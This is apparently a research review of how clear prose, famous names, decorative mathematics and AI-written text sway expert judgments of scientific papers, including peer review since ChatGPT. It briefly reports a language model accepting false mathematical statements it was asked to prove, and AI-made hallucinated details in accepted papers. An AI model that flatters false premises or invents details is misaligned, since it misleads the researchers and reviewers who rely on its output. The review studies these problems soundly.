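Feld, Lines and Ross (2024), in *Writing matters*, found that experts rate whole papers more highly when the writing is clearer. They used 30 papers by economics PhD students in New Zealand. Two professional editors spent about six hours on each paper, rearranging parts of the introduction and polishing the sentences, and the students checked that the edits had not changed the meaning. Thirty economists, all with PhDs and experience as referees, then each rated five papers in the original version and five others in the edited version.

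The economists rated the edited papers 0.20 standard deviations higher for overall quality, or 0.4 points on an 11-point scale. Their stated chance of accepting a paper for a conference rose by 8.4 percentage points, from about 59%. They also thought the edited papers were somewhat more likely to be published in a good journal.

This result may be compatible with Armstrong's, because the editing simplified the text much less. It lowered the reading level of the introductions from 15.3 to 14.7 years of schooling, while Armstrong's easy versions were several years below his originals, on a slightly different index. Together, the two experiments suggest that academics like prose that is a little clearer than usual for their field but dislike prose that is far simpler.

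The economists knew the subject, since the researchers matched papers on macroeconomics with macroeconomists. But the economists spent a median of only 4.5 minutes on each paper, so Feld and colleagues present their result as most informative about quick decisions, such as choosing papers for a conference. An economist who spent a day on the statistics might care less about the prose, but the experiment didn't test this.

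Writing experts rated the edited papers 0.60 standard deviations better written, while the economists rated them only 0.20 better written. The economists also rated the papers' overall quality 0.20 standard deviations higher. This looks like an effect of fluency on perceived quality, but the experiment had no independent measure of how sound each paper was. If bad writing had hidden good work, the editing may have made the economists' ratings more accurate.

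Other researchers have changed only the wording of abstracts. In *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, scholars rated the scientific quality of abstracts written in either standard academic English or comprehensible but non-standard English. They rated the standard versions higher, but the difference was statistically inconclusive. *Hedges, mottes, and baileys* reports a larger effect among psychologists, who rated studies 0.48 to 0.80 standard deviations higher when the abstract used vague statistical language instead of causal language. However, this change in wording also changes the claim. Writing that one thing *causes* another claims more than writing that it *predicts* the other, so a careful reader may reasonably ask for more evidence.

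### Trials of AI-written prose and padded reviews

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write new abstracts for 45 published computer-science papers. They gave 297 people with some training in the field either the original abstracts or the AI-written ones to edit, and paid a bonus if reviewers accepted the result. The 159 reviewers were mostly graduate students. For each edited abstract, three of them compared it with the original and judged whether it did justice to the research.

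When the editors did not know who had written the abstracts, a majority of reviewers accepted 73% of those that began as human writing and 71% of those that began as AI writing. Chance could easily explain the difference. The results show that AI prose edited by a person can satisfy these reviewers about as well as human prose. The experiment didn't test whether fluent prose can hide weak research, because all the research had already passed peer review.

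On average, the editors found the AI-written abstracts more readable and changed about 63 fewer characters in them, but editors with doctorates changed the AI-written abstracts more. Hazra and colleagues suggest that less experienced authors mistake the fluency of such text for quality. That may be true, but editors who make more changes are not necessarily better judges of the text.

*Harnessing GPT for Enhanced Academic Writing* also had experts rate manuscripts, from a trial that randomly gave some of 22 early-career social scientists unrestricted use of GPT-4, so the content could have changed along with the prose. *Style over Substance? (2026)* isolated style better by rewriting papers in different styles while keeping the research the same, and it collected separate scores for soundness and clarity. But the reviewers were language models, so the results can't settle how human specialists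 respond.

The evidence that experts respond to length is better, though it concerns reviews instead of papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review (2026)* cites an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which researchers lengthened reviews without adding useful information, and evaluators rated the longer versions higher. At ICML 2026, area chairs, the researchers who oversee a paper's reviewers, rated reviews 0.20 standard deviations higher for every additional 1,000 characters. The ICML figure is weaker evidence because it is only a correlation, and many of the longer reviews may have been better.

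### Scientists and sweeping claims

A *generic* is a statement about a whole category that doesn't say how many of its members it covers, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events." In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) compared how laypeople and experts read such statements. They showed 18 research conclusions from psychology and biomedicine to 192 people with at most an undergraduate degree and 240 with a higher degree. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". Participants rated how broadly each conclusion applied and how credible it was, on five-point scales.

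Compared with laypeople, psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points lower for how broadly they applied, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. Both groups also rated them less credible, by 0.22 and 0.24 points. Experts from other fields did not differ reliably from laypeople, so Peters and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to knowledge of the relevant field, not to advanced education in general.

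The comparison between fields is weaker than it sounds because it included only 20 scientists from outside psychology. Their ratings of how broadly the generics applied were 0.23 points below the laypeople's, but with so few people, the true difference could be zero or as large as the psychologists'. The contrast with psychologists is clearer for the 19 remaining experts, some of them humanities scholars, who gave almost the same ratings as laypeople.

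A lower rating also isn't necessarily more accurate, because the researchers had no measure of how widely each finding holds. Changing the tense from "reduce" to "reduced" lowered psychologists' ratings of how broadly a conclusion applied by about half a point more than it lowered laypeople's. Peters and colleagues see this as vigilance about overgeneralisation. Yet the tense changes only how much the sentence claims, not how widely the finding holds. If participants were rating the sentence's claim, the psychologists read more closely, but if they were rating the finding itself, the psychologists were more susceptible to the wording.

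### Famous names and mathematical arguments

The clearest evidence that protection depends on being able to check an argument comes from mathematics, where the same people judged some arguments they could verify and some they could not. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009), in *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, ran three online experiments with 190, 71 and 214 research mathematicians. Each participant read three arguments and rated the persuasiveness of each from 0 to 100%. For each argument, the researchers randomly chose whether to tell the participant who had written it.

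The first argument came from Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, who argued that the decimal expansion of π contains a million sevens in a row somewhere, because its digits behave as if they were random. This is a *heuristic* argument, which makes a conclusion plausible without proving it. The second was a picture that J. E. Littlewood had offered as the only proof needed of a theorem about repeatedly applying a function. The third was a formal proof. The first and third experiments used one from a textbook, and the second used one by George Pólya. The table gives the mathematicians' average ratings without and with the source named.

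| Argument | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic (Gowers) | 36 → 46 | 28 → 40 | 24 → 36 |
| Picture (Littlewood) | 36 → 53 | 40 → 64 | 36 → 48 |
| Formal proof (textbook or Pólya) | 82 → 80 | 79 → 79 | 90 → 84 |

A famous name raised the ratings of the heuristic argument and the picture by 10 to 24 points, and all six differences were statistically significant. It did not raise the ratings of the formal proofs. The Pólya comparison involved only 60 people and could have missed a moderate effect. But the precision-weighted average of all three comparisons is a change of about −4 points (95% interval −10 to 1), so a benefit as large as the one for the heuristic argument is very unlikely.

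Inglis and Mejia-Ramos explain this by saying that an author's name affects only the doubt that remains after someone has read the argument. A mathematician who has followed a short proof has little doubt left. With the heuristic argument, one participant sensibly took the author's reputation into account, reasoning that a reputable mathematician would mention any evidence to the contrary.

The mathematicians look a little less reasonable in the third experiment, where they were told to judge whether the claim was true from "the information, and only the information" in the argument. The names still added 11 to 12 points, so the participants either ignored the instruction or could not set the names aside.

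More training can even make readers more susceptible to the influence of a name. In the first experiment, 194 undergraduates also judged the arguments, and Littlewood's name did not make his picture more persuasive to them. Many commented that they had learned that a picture is not a proof, so they were already certain of their judgment. The researchers were more open to pictures and therefore less certain, so the name could influence them more. *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics* reports a separate pair of experiments in which both mathematicians and students found a picture more persuasive when a passage of text described it.

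Ratings of persuasiveness are a rough measure, because people understand the question differently. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2008), in *How persuaded are you?*, distinguish at least five interpretations. Two researchers who didn't know Gowers had written the argument rated it 0% and 100%, apparently because the first was looking for a proof and the second for a reason to find the conjecture plausible. Random assignment prevents such differences from creating a false effect of the author's name, but the average ratings are a poor guide to how convincing any one mathematician found the argument.

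### When mathematicians disagree

None of the arguments in the experiments on famous names contained a planted error, so the results cannot show whether a name makes mathematicians overlook one. Testing this would require a proof that is clearly valid or clearly invalid, which can be hard to arrange even for elementary material. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid, and the mathematicians disagreed substantially. The study used a single argument, so it does not measure how often mathematicians disagree. But it shows that specialists with all the knowledge they need to follow an argument can still reach different verdicts, because they differ in what they require of a proof.

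The explanation based on remaining doubt also predicts that the author's name will start to matter when a proof is too hard to follow or the reader has too little time, because some doubt will remain. In earlier interviews, several mathematicians said that they might spend longer checking before rejecting a step in an expert's proof than in a student's. The formal proofs in these experiments were about a page long or less. A reviewer with two hours to read forty pages of proofs would have far more doubt left, and the experiments have not tested how much a famous name would matter then.

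## Observation: mathematics used for show in economics and machine learning

A famous name did not make a short proof more persuasive to mathematicians who could follow it, but many readers of a technical paper never follow its proofs. Authors can therefore benefit from mathematics that looks rigorous, whether or not it supports their claims. Economists and machine-learning researchers have accused colleagues of using mathematics this way, with detailed examples. There is much less evidence that such mathematics helps a paper succeed.

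### Romer's charge

In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), the economist Paul Romer used the word *mathiness* for a style he had found in papers by several eminent colleagues. Romer argues that good mathematical theory has close links between words and symbols, and equally close links between the theory and things people can observe. For example, Robert Solow's 1956 growth model links the word "capital" to a variable in the equations, to figures in the national accounts, and to actual machines and buildings. Mathiness also mixes words and symbols but links them loosely, so a verbal claim can go beyond what the equations imply, and a theoretical term may not correspond to anything measurable.

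Romer later explained in *Mathiness and Academic Identity* that the objection is to a style that lets authors draw conclusions that do not follow from their models. Romer wants economists to use more mathematics and does not mind if they start from strange assumptions. A mistake in a proof is not mathiness either. For example, a proof in a 2009 paper by Robert Lucas needs the fraction α/γ to be less than 1. But the same page has the formula γ = αγ/(γ + δ), which implies that α = γ + δ, so the fraction is greater than 1 when all three quantities are positive. Romer regards this as an ordinary oversight.

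### What a "location" is

One of the papers Romer attacks is about the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. In the working-paper version, *Technology Capital and the U.S. Current Account*, McGrattan and Prescott (2008) report that these subsidiaries earned an average of 9.4% a year after tax between 1982 and 2006, while foreign companies' subsidiaries in the United States earned only 3.2%. They attribute over 60% of the difference to investments that official statistics mismeasure. Some of these investments build *technology capital*, meaning know-how and brands that a company can use in many places at once.

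In their model, each unit of technology capital can support one operation per "location". A country with N locations and M units therefore has NM operations. Suppose that they share the country's labour and other capital, Z, equally, and that an operation with z of these inputs produces Az^(1−φ). Total output is then

Y = NM × A × (Z/NM)^(1−φ) = A(NM)^φ Z^(1−φ),

where A is the level of technology and McGrattan and Prescott set φ to 0.07. The algebra is correct, but it is unclear what N stands for. As Romer points out, locations have no unit of measurement and nobody can observe them. McGrattan and Prescott assume that their number is proportional to the population, and use the population itself for N.

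Romer asks what happens if a country gains children and retirees but no workers. If the new residents increase the population by 10%, N also rises by 10%, and output is multiplied by 1.1^0.07, an increase of about 0.7%. Nobody is working more and no company has invested, and the model does not explain where the extra output comes from.

Romer writes that McGrattan and Prescott assert the link to population with no explanation. The 2008 version does give a reason: a foreign company can set up more operations in a country with many consumers, like the United States, than in one with few, like Belgium. But in the model all companies make the same good, sell it at a given market price and ship it anywhere for free, so a shortage of local customers cannot limit their operations. The reason is plausible for real shops but has no counterpart in the equations, which is the kind of slippage Romer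 means.

McGrattan and Prescott also conclude that slower population growth in the countries where American companies invest explains much of the recent decline in the US trade balance. Population enters their model partly through the number of locations, N, so doubts about N also apply to this conclusion. The estimate about subsidiaries' returns may be safer, because the formula for measured returns does not contain N directly.

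Locations also matter to a larger dispute about how companies earn money from ideas. Ideas are *nonrival*, meaning that one factory can use them without stopping another from doing so, while machines and hours of labour are rival. Dietrich Vollrath, in a post that Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* reprints, lists three statements and notes that only two of them can be true together:

- Doubling all rival inputs doubles output.
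- Each rival input earns its marginal product, the output that one more unit of it would add.
- Ideas earn something.

If the first two statements are true, payments to labour and machines use up all the output and leave nothing for ideas. Romer gives up the second and lets innovators have some market power. McGrattan and Prescott want every company to take market prices as given, so they give up the first. In their formula, doubling Z while N and M stay the same raises output by only 91%. Labour and ordinary capital then earn 93% of output, leaving 7% for technology capital. According to Vollrath, the locations are there only to make the first statement false. The model's account of how ideas earn money under perfect competition therefore depends on a quantity that nobody can measure.

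Critics can also misread loose wording. In *Ed Prescott is No Robert Solow, No Gary Becker*, Romer calculates that Wal-Mart must be using more than 300 million units of technology capital, one for each American. But in the 2008 version of the model, a single unit serves every location at once, so the model implies one unit and an operation for every resident. The number of operations also means little, because assuming one location per thousand people would make no difference once the parameter A is adjusted to match.

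In the same post, Romer answers the blogger Noah Smith, who had asked whether this theory was any worse than Solow's or than Gary Becker's theory of human capital. Romer replies that economists went on to measure what Solow and Becker had defined, and that Solow's concepts now shape official statistics. He offers to bet $10,000 that "location" will never lead to a revision of those statistics. A new concept cannot yet have such a record, so this test can only be applied later, but anyone can ask about the retirees immediately.

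### The market for lemons

Romer worries less about any single paper than about the effect of many such papers on readers. He compares the problem to the used-car market described by the economist George Akerlof. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay only the price of an average car. Owners of good cars then stop selling, which lowers the average quality further.

Suppose checking a mathematical paper takes a reader 10 hours. A paper with real theory saves that reader 30 hours of later work, while one with mathiness saves none. If half of all papers contain real theory, checking a paper saves 15 hours on average, which is more than it takes. If only a quarter do, checking saves 7.5 hours, so readers stop doing it. Careful authors then gain nothing from the extra work of tying their words to their equations, so they stop too, and only mathiness is left. With these invented figures,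 readers stop checking once fewer than a third of papers contain real theory.

Romer suspects that growth theory may already have reached this point. Lucas's faulty proof got past colleagues, reviewers and editors. A 2014 paper by Lucas and Benjamin Moll claims that two versions of a model are "observationally equivalent". In one version, growth settles at a positive rate γ. In the other, people's knowledge is limited at first, and new knowledge arrives at a very low rate β. This economy eventually grows at the rate γ too, but the lower β is, the longer that takes. If g is the growth rate at date T in the second version, the result depends on the order in which one takes the limits:

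lim(β→0) lim(T→∞) g = γ, but lim(T→∞) lim(β→0) g = 0.

Anyone who measures growth must do so at a particular date. If the change takes a million years, an economist who measures growth after a thousand years will see almost none in the second economy and can easily tell it from the first. Romer and others told Lucas and Moll about the problem, but Lucas and Moll kept the claim and the *Journal of Political Economy* published it.

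A few papers from one branch of economics are weak evidence about the whole discipline. In Digitopoly's *Mathiness*, the economist Joshua Gans calls the idea that mathiness is spreading "worth testing". If trust in mathematical writing had collapsed completely, equations should no longer impress readers, but Eriksson's nonsense equation still raised ratings among readers with degrees in the humanities and social sciences.

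### Replies to Romer

Much of the public defence came from economists Romer's paper had not named. One of them, David Andolfatto, defended a sentence in which Lucas says adding books and blueprints to a growth model as capital "does not by itself provide an engine of sustained growth". Romer considers this false, because in some models a growing variety of capital goods does sustain growth. Andolfatto suggests that Lucas could have written "not necessarily", which would make the sentence true, and says the quarrel is about English, not mathematics.

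But Romer's complaint is about the link between the English and the mathematics. On the milder reading, the sentence gives no reason to leave books out of the model. Romer's *Why the Mathiness in Lucas (2009) Matters* explains why leaving them out makes a difference. People in Lucas's model learn by meeting each other. If someone with exceptionally productive knowledge could write it down, they could enrich everyone, so the model has to rule this out to limit growth.

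Other defenders conceded some of the facts. In *Feynman Integrity*, Romer reproduces a public exchange with Luis Garicano, who agreed that Lucas and Moll should have been more open about one of their assumptions but said Lucas was still less guilty of mathiness than 99% of economists. In a post quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, Romer reports that sympathisers of Lucas also conceded the omission but said that all economists do such things. Romer is our only source for these conversations. If the sympathisers were right about other economists, that would support Romer's fears about the profession.

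Romer's account of the motive is harder to defend. He says these economists are engaged in academic politics, protecting their group's commitment to models in which companies take prices as given. Garicano wrote, "I deny the motive." Andolfatto, who had built such a model with Glenn MacDonald, says they made the assumption for convenience. He thinks Romer may simply be frustrated that a rival approach has survived. Gans suspects that, outside macroeconomics, mathiness has more to do with competition for space in top journals than with politics. Watson, a political economist, objects to Romer's view that lasting disagreement is a sign of unscientific behaviour, arguing that economists may disagree because they want different things from economic institutions.

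The main charge does not depend on the author's motive, because readers can compare a paper's words with its equations without knowing why the author wrote them. In *Needs More Math Needs More Cowbell*, Romer agrees with Vollrath that Romer's own motives are irrelevant for the same reason.

A bigger difficulty is that people who accept the term "mathiness" disagree about which papers deserve it. Romer used work by Per Krusell and Tony Smith to criticise the theory in a paper by Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman. In Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality*, Brad DeLong answers that Krusell and Smith are the ones guilty of mathiness. Romer's historical example is Joan Robinson, who attacked the idea that economists can add up different kinds of capital. But according to Econlib's *Did Paul Romer Just Call for a Witch Hunt*, Robinson won that argument. If experts cannot agree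 on individual cases, a count of mathiness across a literature would mean little.

### Theorems in machine-learning papers

Vollrath separates mathiness from what he calls "decorative math", which Bruegel's *Mathiness in economics* describes as additions to a model that do not change its conclusions. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, applied Romer's term "mathiness" to machine learning but used it for both practices. Early in Lipton's PhD, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations. The colleague thought that reviewers take equations as a sign of technical depth even when they are hard to decipher, but was not recommending this as good science.

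One of their examples is the paper that introduced Adam, a method for training neural networks. Training means adjusting a network's parameters to reduce its *loss*, a measure of its errors. The paper shows that Adam works well in experiments, and also includes a theorem for *convex* losses. A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so it has no separate valleys in which a method could get stuck.

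The theorem concerns a series of convex losses f₁, f₂ and so on. If θₜ is Adam's choice of parameters at step t and θ* is the best fixed choice in hindsight, the theorem states that the average shortfall,

(1/T) × Σ [fₜ(θₜ) − fₜ(θ*)],

falls towards zero as the number of steps T grows.

The losses of neural networks are generally not convex. For example, the simple non-convex function f(x) = x⁴ − 2x² + 0.5x has one valley near x = 0.93 (value about −0.52) and a deeper one near x = −1.06 (value about −1.51). A method that starts at x = 2 and follows the slope downhill in small steps stops in the shallower valley. We cannot infer from a guarantee for convex losses how well a method will work on such a function, let alone on a neural network.

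| | What the theorem covers | What the paper needs |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of loss | Convex | Mostly non-convex |
| Result | The average shortfall tends to zero | Good parameters after a practical amount of training |
| Support | A proof, later found to be wrong | Experiments |

The theorem would thus have given little support to the paper's main claim even with a correct proof, because that claim rested on the experiments. For the same reason, the faulty proof did not undermine the claim. Machine-checking the proof would have prevented the error, but the theorem would still have given the claim little support. Lipton and Steinhardt call such additions *spurious theorems* and admit to one of their own, Steinhardt's discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains", which had little to do with the algorithm in the same paper.

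I think Adam is closer to decorative mathematics than to what Romer described. Its convergence theorem openly assumes convexity, so it doesn't mislead anyone who reads the assumption, but it can mislead a reviewer who notices only that the paper contains such a theorem.

Another example involves slippage between words and mathematics. A paper on why neural networks are hard to train cites work in statistical physics for the claim that, in high dimensions, local minima are "likely to have an error very close to that of the global minimum". This sounds like a theorem, but it could mean either that the gap in error shrinks to zero as the number of dimensions grows, or just that the gap is small in typical settings. Lipton and Steinhardt think the claim is partly of the second kind. Without a precise statement, a reader cannot tell what evidence would count against it.

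They also object to authors who cite real theorems to support claims the theorems don't prove. According to the *no free lunch theorem*, roughly, no learning method beats another on average across all possible problems. Some authors use it to justify methods that come without guarantees, but the theorem still allows researchers to prove guarantees for narrower classes of problems.

Lipton and Steinhardt wrote to start a debate, and chose examples from their own work and from established researchers they admire. They say they are speculating when they call these patterns a growing trend. Their paper shows that respected researchers did these things before 2018, but not how often, or whether reviewers rewarded them for it.

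### Whether mathematics pays

In *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019) compared the wording of accepted and rejected submissions to ACL 2018, a large conference on language technology. They found that some three-part phrases were unusually common in accepted papers, including the mathematical fragment "(z x)" and "statistical significance of". Accepted papers were also more likely to cite recent work, mention supplementary material and promise to release code or data.

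This is slight evidence that equations help. Gao and colleagues picked the phrases by hand from a longer list and did not publish the corresponding phrases for rejected papers. The fragment probably comes from expressions such as p(z | x), which are typical of certain probabilistic models, so it may indicate that a paper is about a fashionable topic rather than that it contains a lot of mathematics.

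Researchers can also study the value of equations by testing whether papers that contain them are easier to reproduce. Raff (2021), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, uses data from an earlier attempt to independently reproduce 255 machine-learning papers, which succeeded for 162 of them. The number of equations was related to success when considered alone (p = 0.004). When Raff analysed all the papers' features together, the relationship was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.48 and 0.74 in two models).

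In a more flexible model of reproduction time, papers with no equations took longer to reproduce and those with up to about five per page took less time, which suggests that a moderate number of equations helps. Whether a paper looked intimidating made no significant difference in this model. Readability mattered much more. In a simpler model, papers with "excellent" readability took less than a quarter as long to reproduce, other things being equal.

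One person made all of these attempts and also judged how readable and how intimidating the papers were. Raff had usable dates for only 90 of the successful attempts, and the periods between those dates include time spent on other things. The results also concern whether equations help someone rebuild a method, not whether they impress reviewers.

In biology, equations seem to put readers off. Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, found that papers in ecology and evolution received 28% fewer citations for each additional equation per page of the main text. Most of the lost citations would have come from non-theoretical papers, and equations in an appendix did not reduce citations. This is consistent with the advice Lipton received, because a reviewer has to give an opinion on a paper, while other readers can ignore it.

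Appearance alone can also predict a paper's status. For *Deep Paper Gestalt* (2018), Jia-Bin Huang trained an image classifier on pictures of computer-vision papers. It rejected half of the "bad" papers while wrongly rejecting only 0.4% of the good ones. The "bad" papers, however, had appeared at workshops, which are less selective than the main conferences, and were not actual rejections. The result shows that polish and status go together in this field, but not that polish swayed reviewers.

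We can't tell from these correlations whether the mathematics was useful or only for show, because a count of equations or theorems includes both kinds. Suppose a conference receives 200 papers. Forty contain a theorem their argument needs, forty contain one it doesn't need, and 120 contain none. The table shows how many papers reviewers would accept if they rewarded only useful theorems, and how many if they rewarded any theorem.

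| What reviewers reward | Needed theorem | Spurious theorem | No theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only useful theorems | 20 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 30 of 120 |
| Any theorem | 15 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 30 of 120 |

In both cases, reviewers accept 30 of the 80 papers with a theorem (38%) and 30 of the 120 without one (25%). A researcher who only counts theorems can't tell the cases apart, although spurious theorems help authors only in the second. The researcher would have to judge whether each paper needs its theorem, or add irrelevant mathematics to randomly chosen papers, as Eriksson did with abstracts.

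Even the first of these methods would leave other explanations open, such as the authors' training or the topic of the paper.

### Proofs from language models

Language models have made it much easier to produce something that looks like a proof. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, altered problems from that year's mathematics competitions so that the statements to be proved were false. The best model they tested, GPT-5, accepted the false statement 29% of the time. Newer models are much better at mathematics, so this figure is probably out of date.

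Romer argues that mathiness spreads because it takes less work to produce than real theory and readers cannot easily tell them apart. A model that writes convincing but invalid proofs makes mathiness even easier to produce. But models that can write valid proofs also make real theory easier to produce, and models that can find errors make it easier to check. In the invented example above, if checking a paper took two hours instead of ten, checking would remain worthwhile until fewer than one paper in fifteen contained real theory. Faster checking would only help in this way if it also covered the link between the mathematics and the claims made in words, where Romer found the problem.

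## Observation: scientific publishing since AI writing tools

Until late 2022, fluent academic English took time to write, especially for researchers who had learned it as a second language. After ChatGPT was released that November, it took almost no time. Two large studies have since compared how readable papers are with how they fared in peer review, one using preprints from across the sciences and the other using submissions to a single management journal. Both use the same readability formula but differ on which end of its scale indicates good writing.

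### A reversal in what complex prose predicts

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (mainly physical and mathematical sciences), bioRxiv (mainly biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences). To detect AI-assisted writing, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then compared word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites. They classed a later abstract as AI-assisted if its words were close enough to those of the rewrites. Authors who started using AI then posted 36% (arXiv) to 60% (SSRN) more papers than similar authors who did not.

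To measure how complex the writing was, they reversed the sign of the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is

206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

A text that averages 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores 43. One that averages 25 words and 1.9 syllables scores 21, and the lower score means it is harder to read. The formula doesn't measure meaning, so shuffling the words within each sentence would not change the score.

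Kusumegi and colleagues used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for the quality of over 260,000 preprints from 2023 onwards. Among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published. AI-assisted papers had more complex prose on average, but among them, those with the most complex prose were less likely to be published. The reversal appeared in all three repositories, and also when the researchers counted only syllables per word or looked at promotional language.

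A preprint from early 2024 had only a few months to get published, so the researchers controlled for the month as well as the field. They also repeated the analysis on all 7,243 submissions to the ICLR 2024 conference, with scores from 28,000 reviews as the outcome instead of publication. Scores rose with complexity among human-written submissions but fell with complexity among AI-assisted ones.

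A cue that is easy to produce becomes a warning sign if weaker papers use more of it. But the AI-assisted group includes both researchers who had a model fix a few sentences and researchers who had it write everything. If models write more complex prose than people do, complexity within this group may only show how much of the text a model wrote. The reversal would then reflect how much researchers used AI, and complex prose itself might matter little.

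Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect, since researchers chose whether to use AI. Their detector uses only abstracts and misses AI text that authors have edited heavily. Some of the most careful AI users are therefore probably in the human-written group, which could exaggerate the contrast. The data also end before reasoning models arrived, and newer models may write differently.

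### The same score as a sign of bad writing

In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026 at *Organization Science*, the management journal they edit. They scored the texts for AI writing with Pangram, a commercial detector, which classed nearly everything from before ChatGPT as human.

The journal received 42% more submissions in 2024 and 2025 than in the two years before, and AI-written text accounts for nearly all of the growth. The average abstract also became harder to read. Its Flesch score in January 2026 was 1.28 standard deviations lower than five years earlier.

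Gartenberg and colleagues call this a decline in writing quality, while Kusumegi and colleagues treat the same kind of prose as a traditional sign of merit. Experiments with academic readers give each side some support. In Armstrong's study, management academics rated ordinary academic prose above simplified versions. In an experiment by Feld and colleagues, economists preferred the edited papers, which were slightly easier to read, although Kusumegi and colleagues cite this experiment as earlier evidence that complex writing goes with merit. Nearly everyone who reviewed the *Organization Science* report before publication asked whether its formulas measure writing quality.

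By the report's other measures, AI prose has more jargon and more nouns like "operationalization", but also fewer hedges, fewer passive verbs and more specifics such as numbers. It therefore looks technical and sounds confident but is harder to read. This kind of polish differs from the ease of reading that the fluency experiments varied.

The table shows what happened to submissions after ChatGPT's release. Readability is in standard deviations, and higher means easier.

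| Detector's score for the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% AI | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | 0.04 |
| 15–30% AI | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | −0.33 |
| 30–70% AI | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | −0.61 |
| Over 70% AI | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | −1.27 |

Readability falls steadily as the AI score rises, which fits the suspicion that AI-assisted papers are more complex when a model wrote more of the text.

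Gartenberg and colleagues describe the rejection of AI-driven writing as near-universal, but the journal rejects most papers anyway. Among papers that had received a decision, it rejected 96% of the most AI-written group and 88% of the least AI-written group. Their overall rejection rates are closer, at 87.1% and 84.6%, but these include papers without a decision. In the most AI-written group, 46 of the 473 papers had received neither a rejection nor an invitation to revise, presumably because they were still under review.

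Editors did most of this filtering before any reviewer saw the papers. Among papers that were sent to reviewers and received a decision, 15% of the most AI-written got an invitation to revise, compared with 23% of the least AI-written. The 15% figure is based on only 98 papers.

AI may not have made the papers worse. When the researchers compared papers by the same author, AI use no longer predicted the editors' decisions. Authors with weaker papers may use AI more, or editors may have been judging the authors. Career incentives probably matter too. After a 2005 ranking, 48 business schools published much more in a set of ranked journals. Gartenberg and colleagues matched them with 48 schools that had not. After ChatGPT appeared, AI-assisted submissions grew more at the schools that had responded to the ranking.

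### Whether the experts were fooled

Kusumegi and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to papers with complex AI language. This makes it doubtful that such language "often disguises weak scientific contributions" from reviewers, as the paper's conclusion might suggest. Editors at *Organization Science* also rejected most of the heavily AI-written papers. If polish easily deceived experts, these papers should have done better than others.

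But both studies measure quality by what editors and reviewers decided, so they count an unsound paper as good if it was approved. Finding such mistakes would require an independent check of the accepted papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference that comes closer, because the organisers knew of an inserted flaw. Only one of 79 human reviews identified it. The result is not evidence about AI prose in particular, but it shows that a favourable review may reveal little about whether a paper is sound.

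Some faulty work has passed peer review. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) cites a report by GPTZero, another detection company, of 100 hallucinations (details that an AI made up) in papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. The conference accepted 5,290 papers that year. A made-up detail shows that nobody checked that detail, but it does not make the paper's argument wrong.

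Gartenberg and colleagues found that, among papers that one journal rejected, 1.9% of the most AI-written appeared in other journals, compared with 0.8% of the least AI-written. The 1.9% is only about eight papers, and none of them appeared in a selective journal.

The penalty for AI-written text looks smaller in newer figures from machine-learning conferences. Pangram, the company behind the detector, found that ICLR 2026 submissions with more AI text received lower scores. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) reports that AI scores have risen at both NeurIPS and ICLR, and faster among papers that were not accepted. But *MELD* (2026), which introduces another detector, shows that ICLR's acceptance rate hardly varied across the nine-tenths of abstracts that looked least AI-written. The rate was lower only in the top tenth, at 39% in 2025 compared with about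 43% for the rest. Moderate use of AI therefore seems to have little effect on acceptance.

Rejection rates are harder to interpret from 2026 onwards, because conferences have begun to act on the results of AI detectors. NeurIPS (2026) required anyone submitting a position paper, which argues for a view, to write the text largely themselves. The detector Pangram flagged every passage in 28.2% of the 969 submissions, up from 8.2% the year before. The organisers rejected 178 papers without review and requested evidence of the authors' own work for another 123. Such rejections do not show that an expert recognised a weak argument despite fluent prose. The 28.2% figure also depends on passage length, and fell to 2.2% when the organisers cut the passages from about 300 words to about 100.

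Some submissions look like finished papers but lack the findings. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 that contain admissions that results are made up, or blanks where results should be. One has five tables whose captions describe the values as "simulated placeholder results". Shah found these papers with an automated search, checked them by hand, and points out that the statements don't prove that AI was involved. This kind of search misses papers whose authors deleted such notes before submitting.

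### AI-written reviews

Reviewers also use AI writing tools. Over 30% of recent reviews at *Organization Science* show some AI writing, and *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) estimates that 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026 were almost fully AI-generated.

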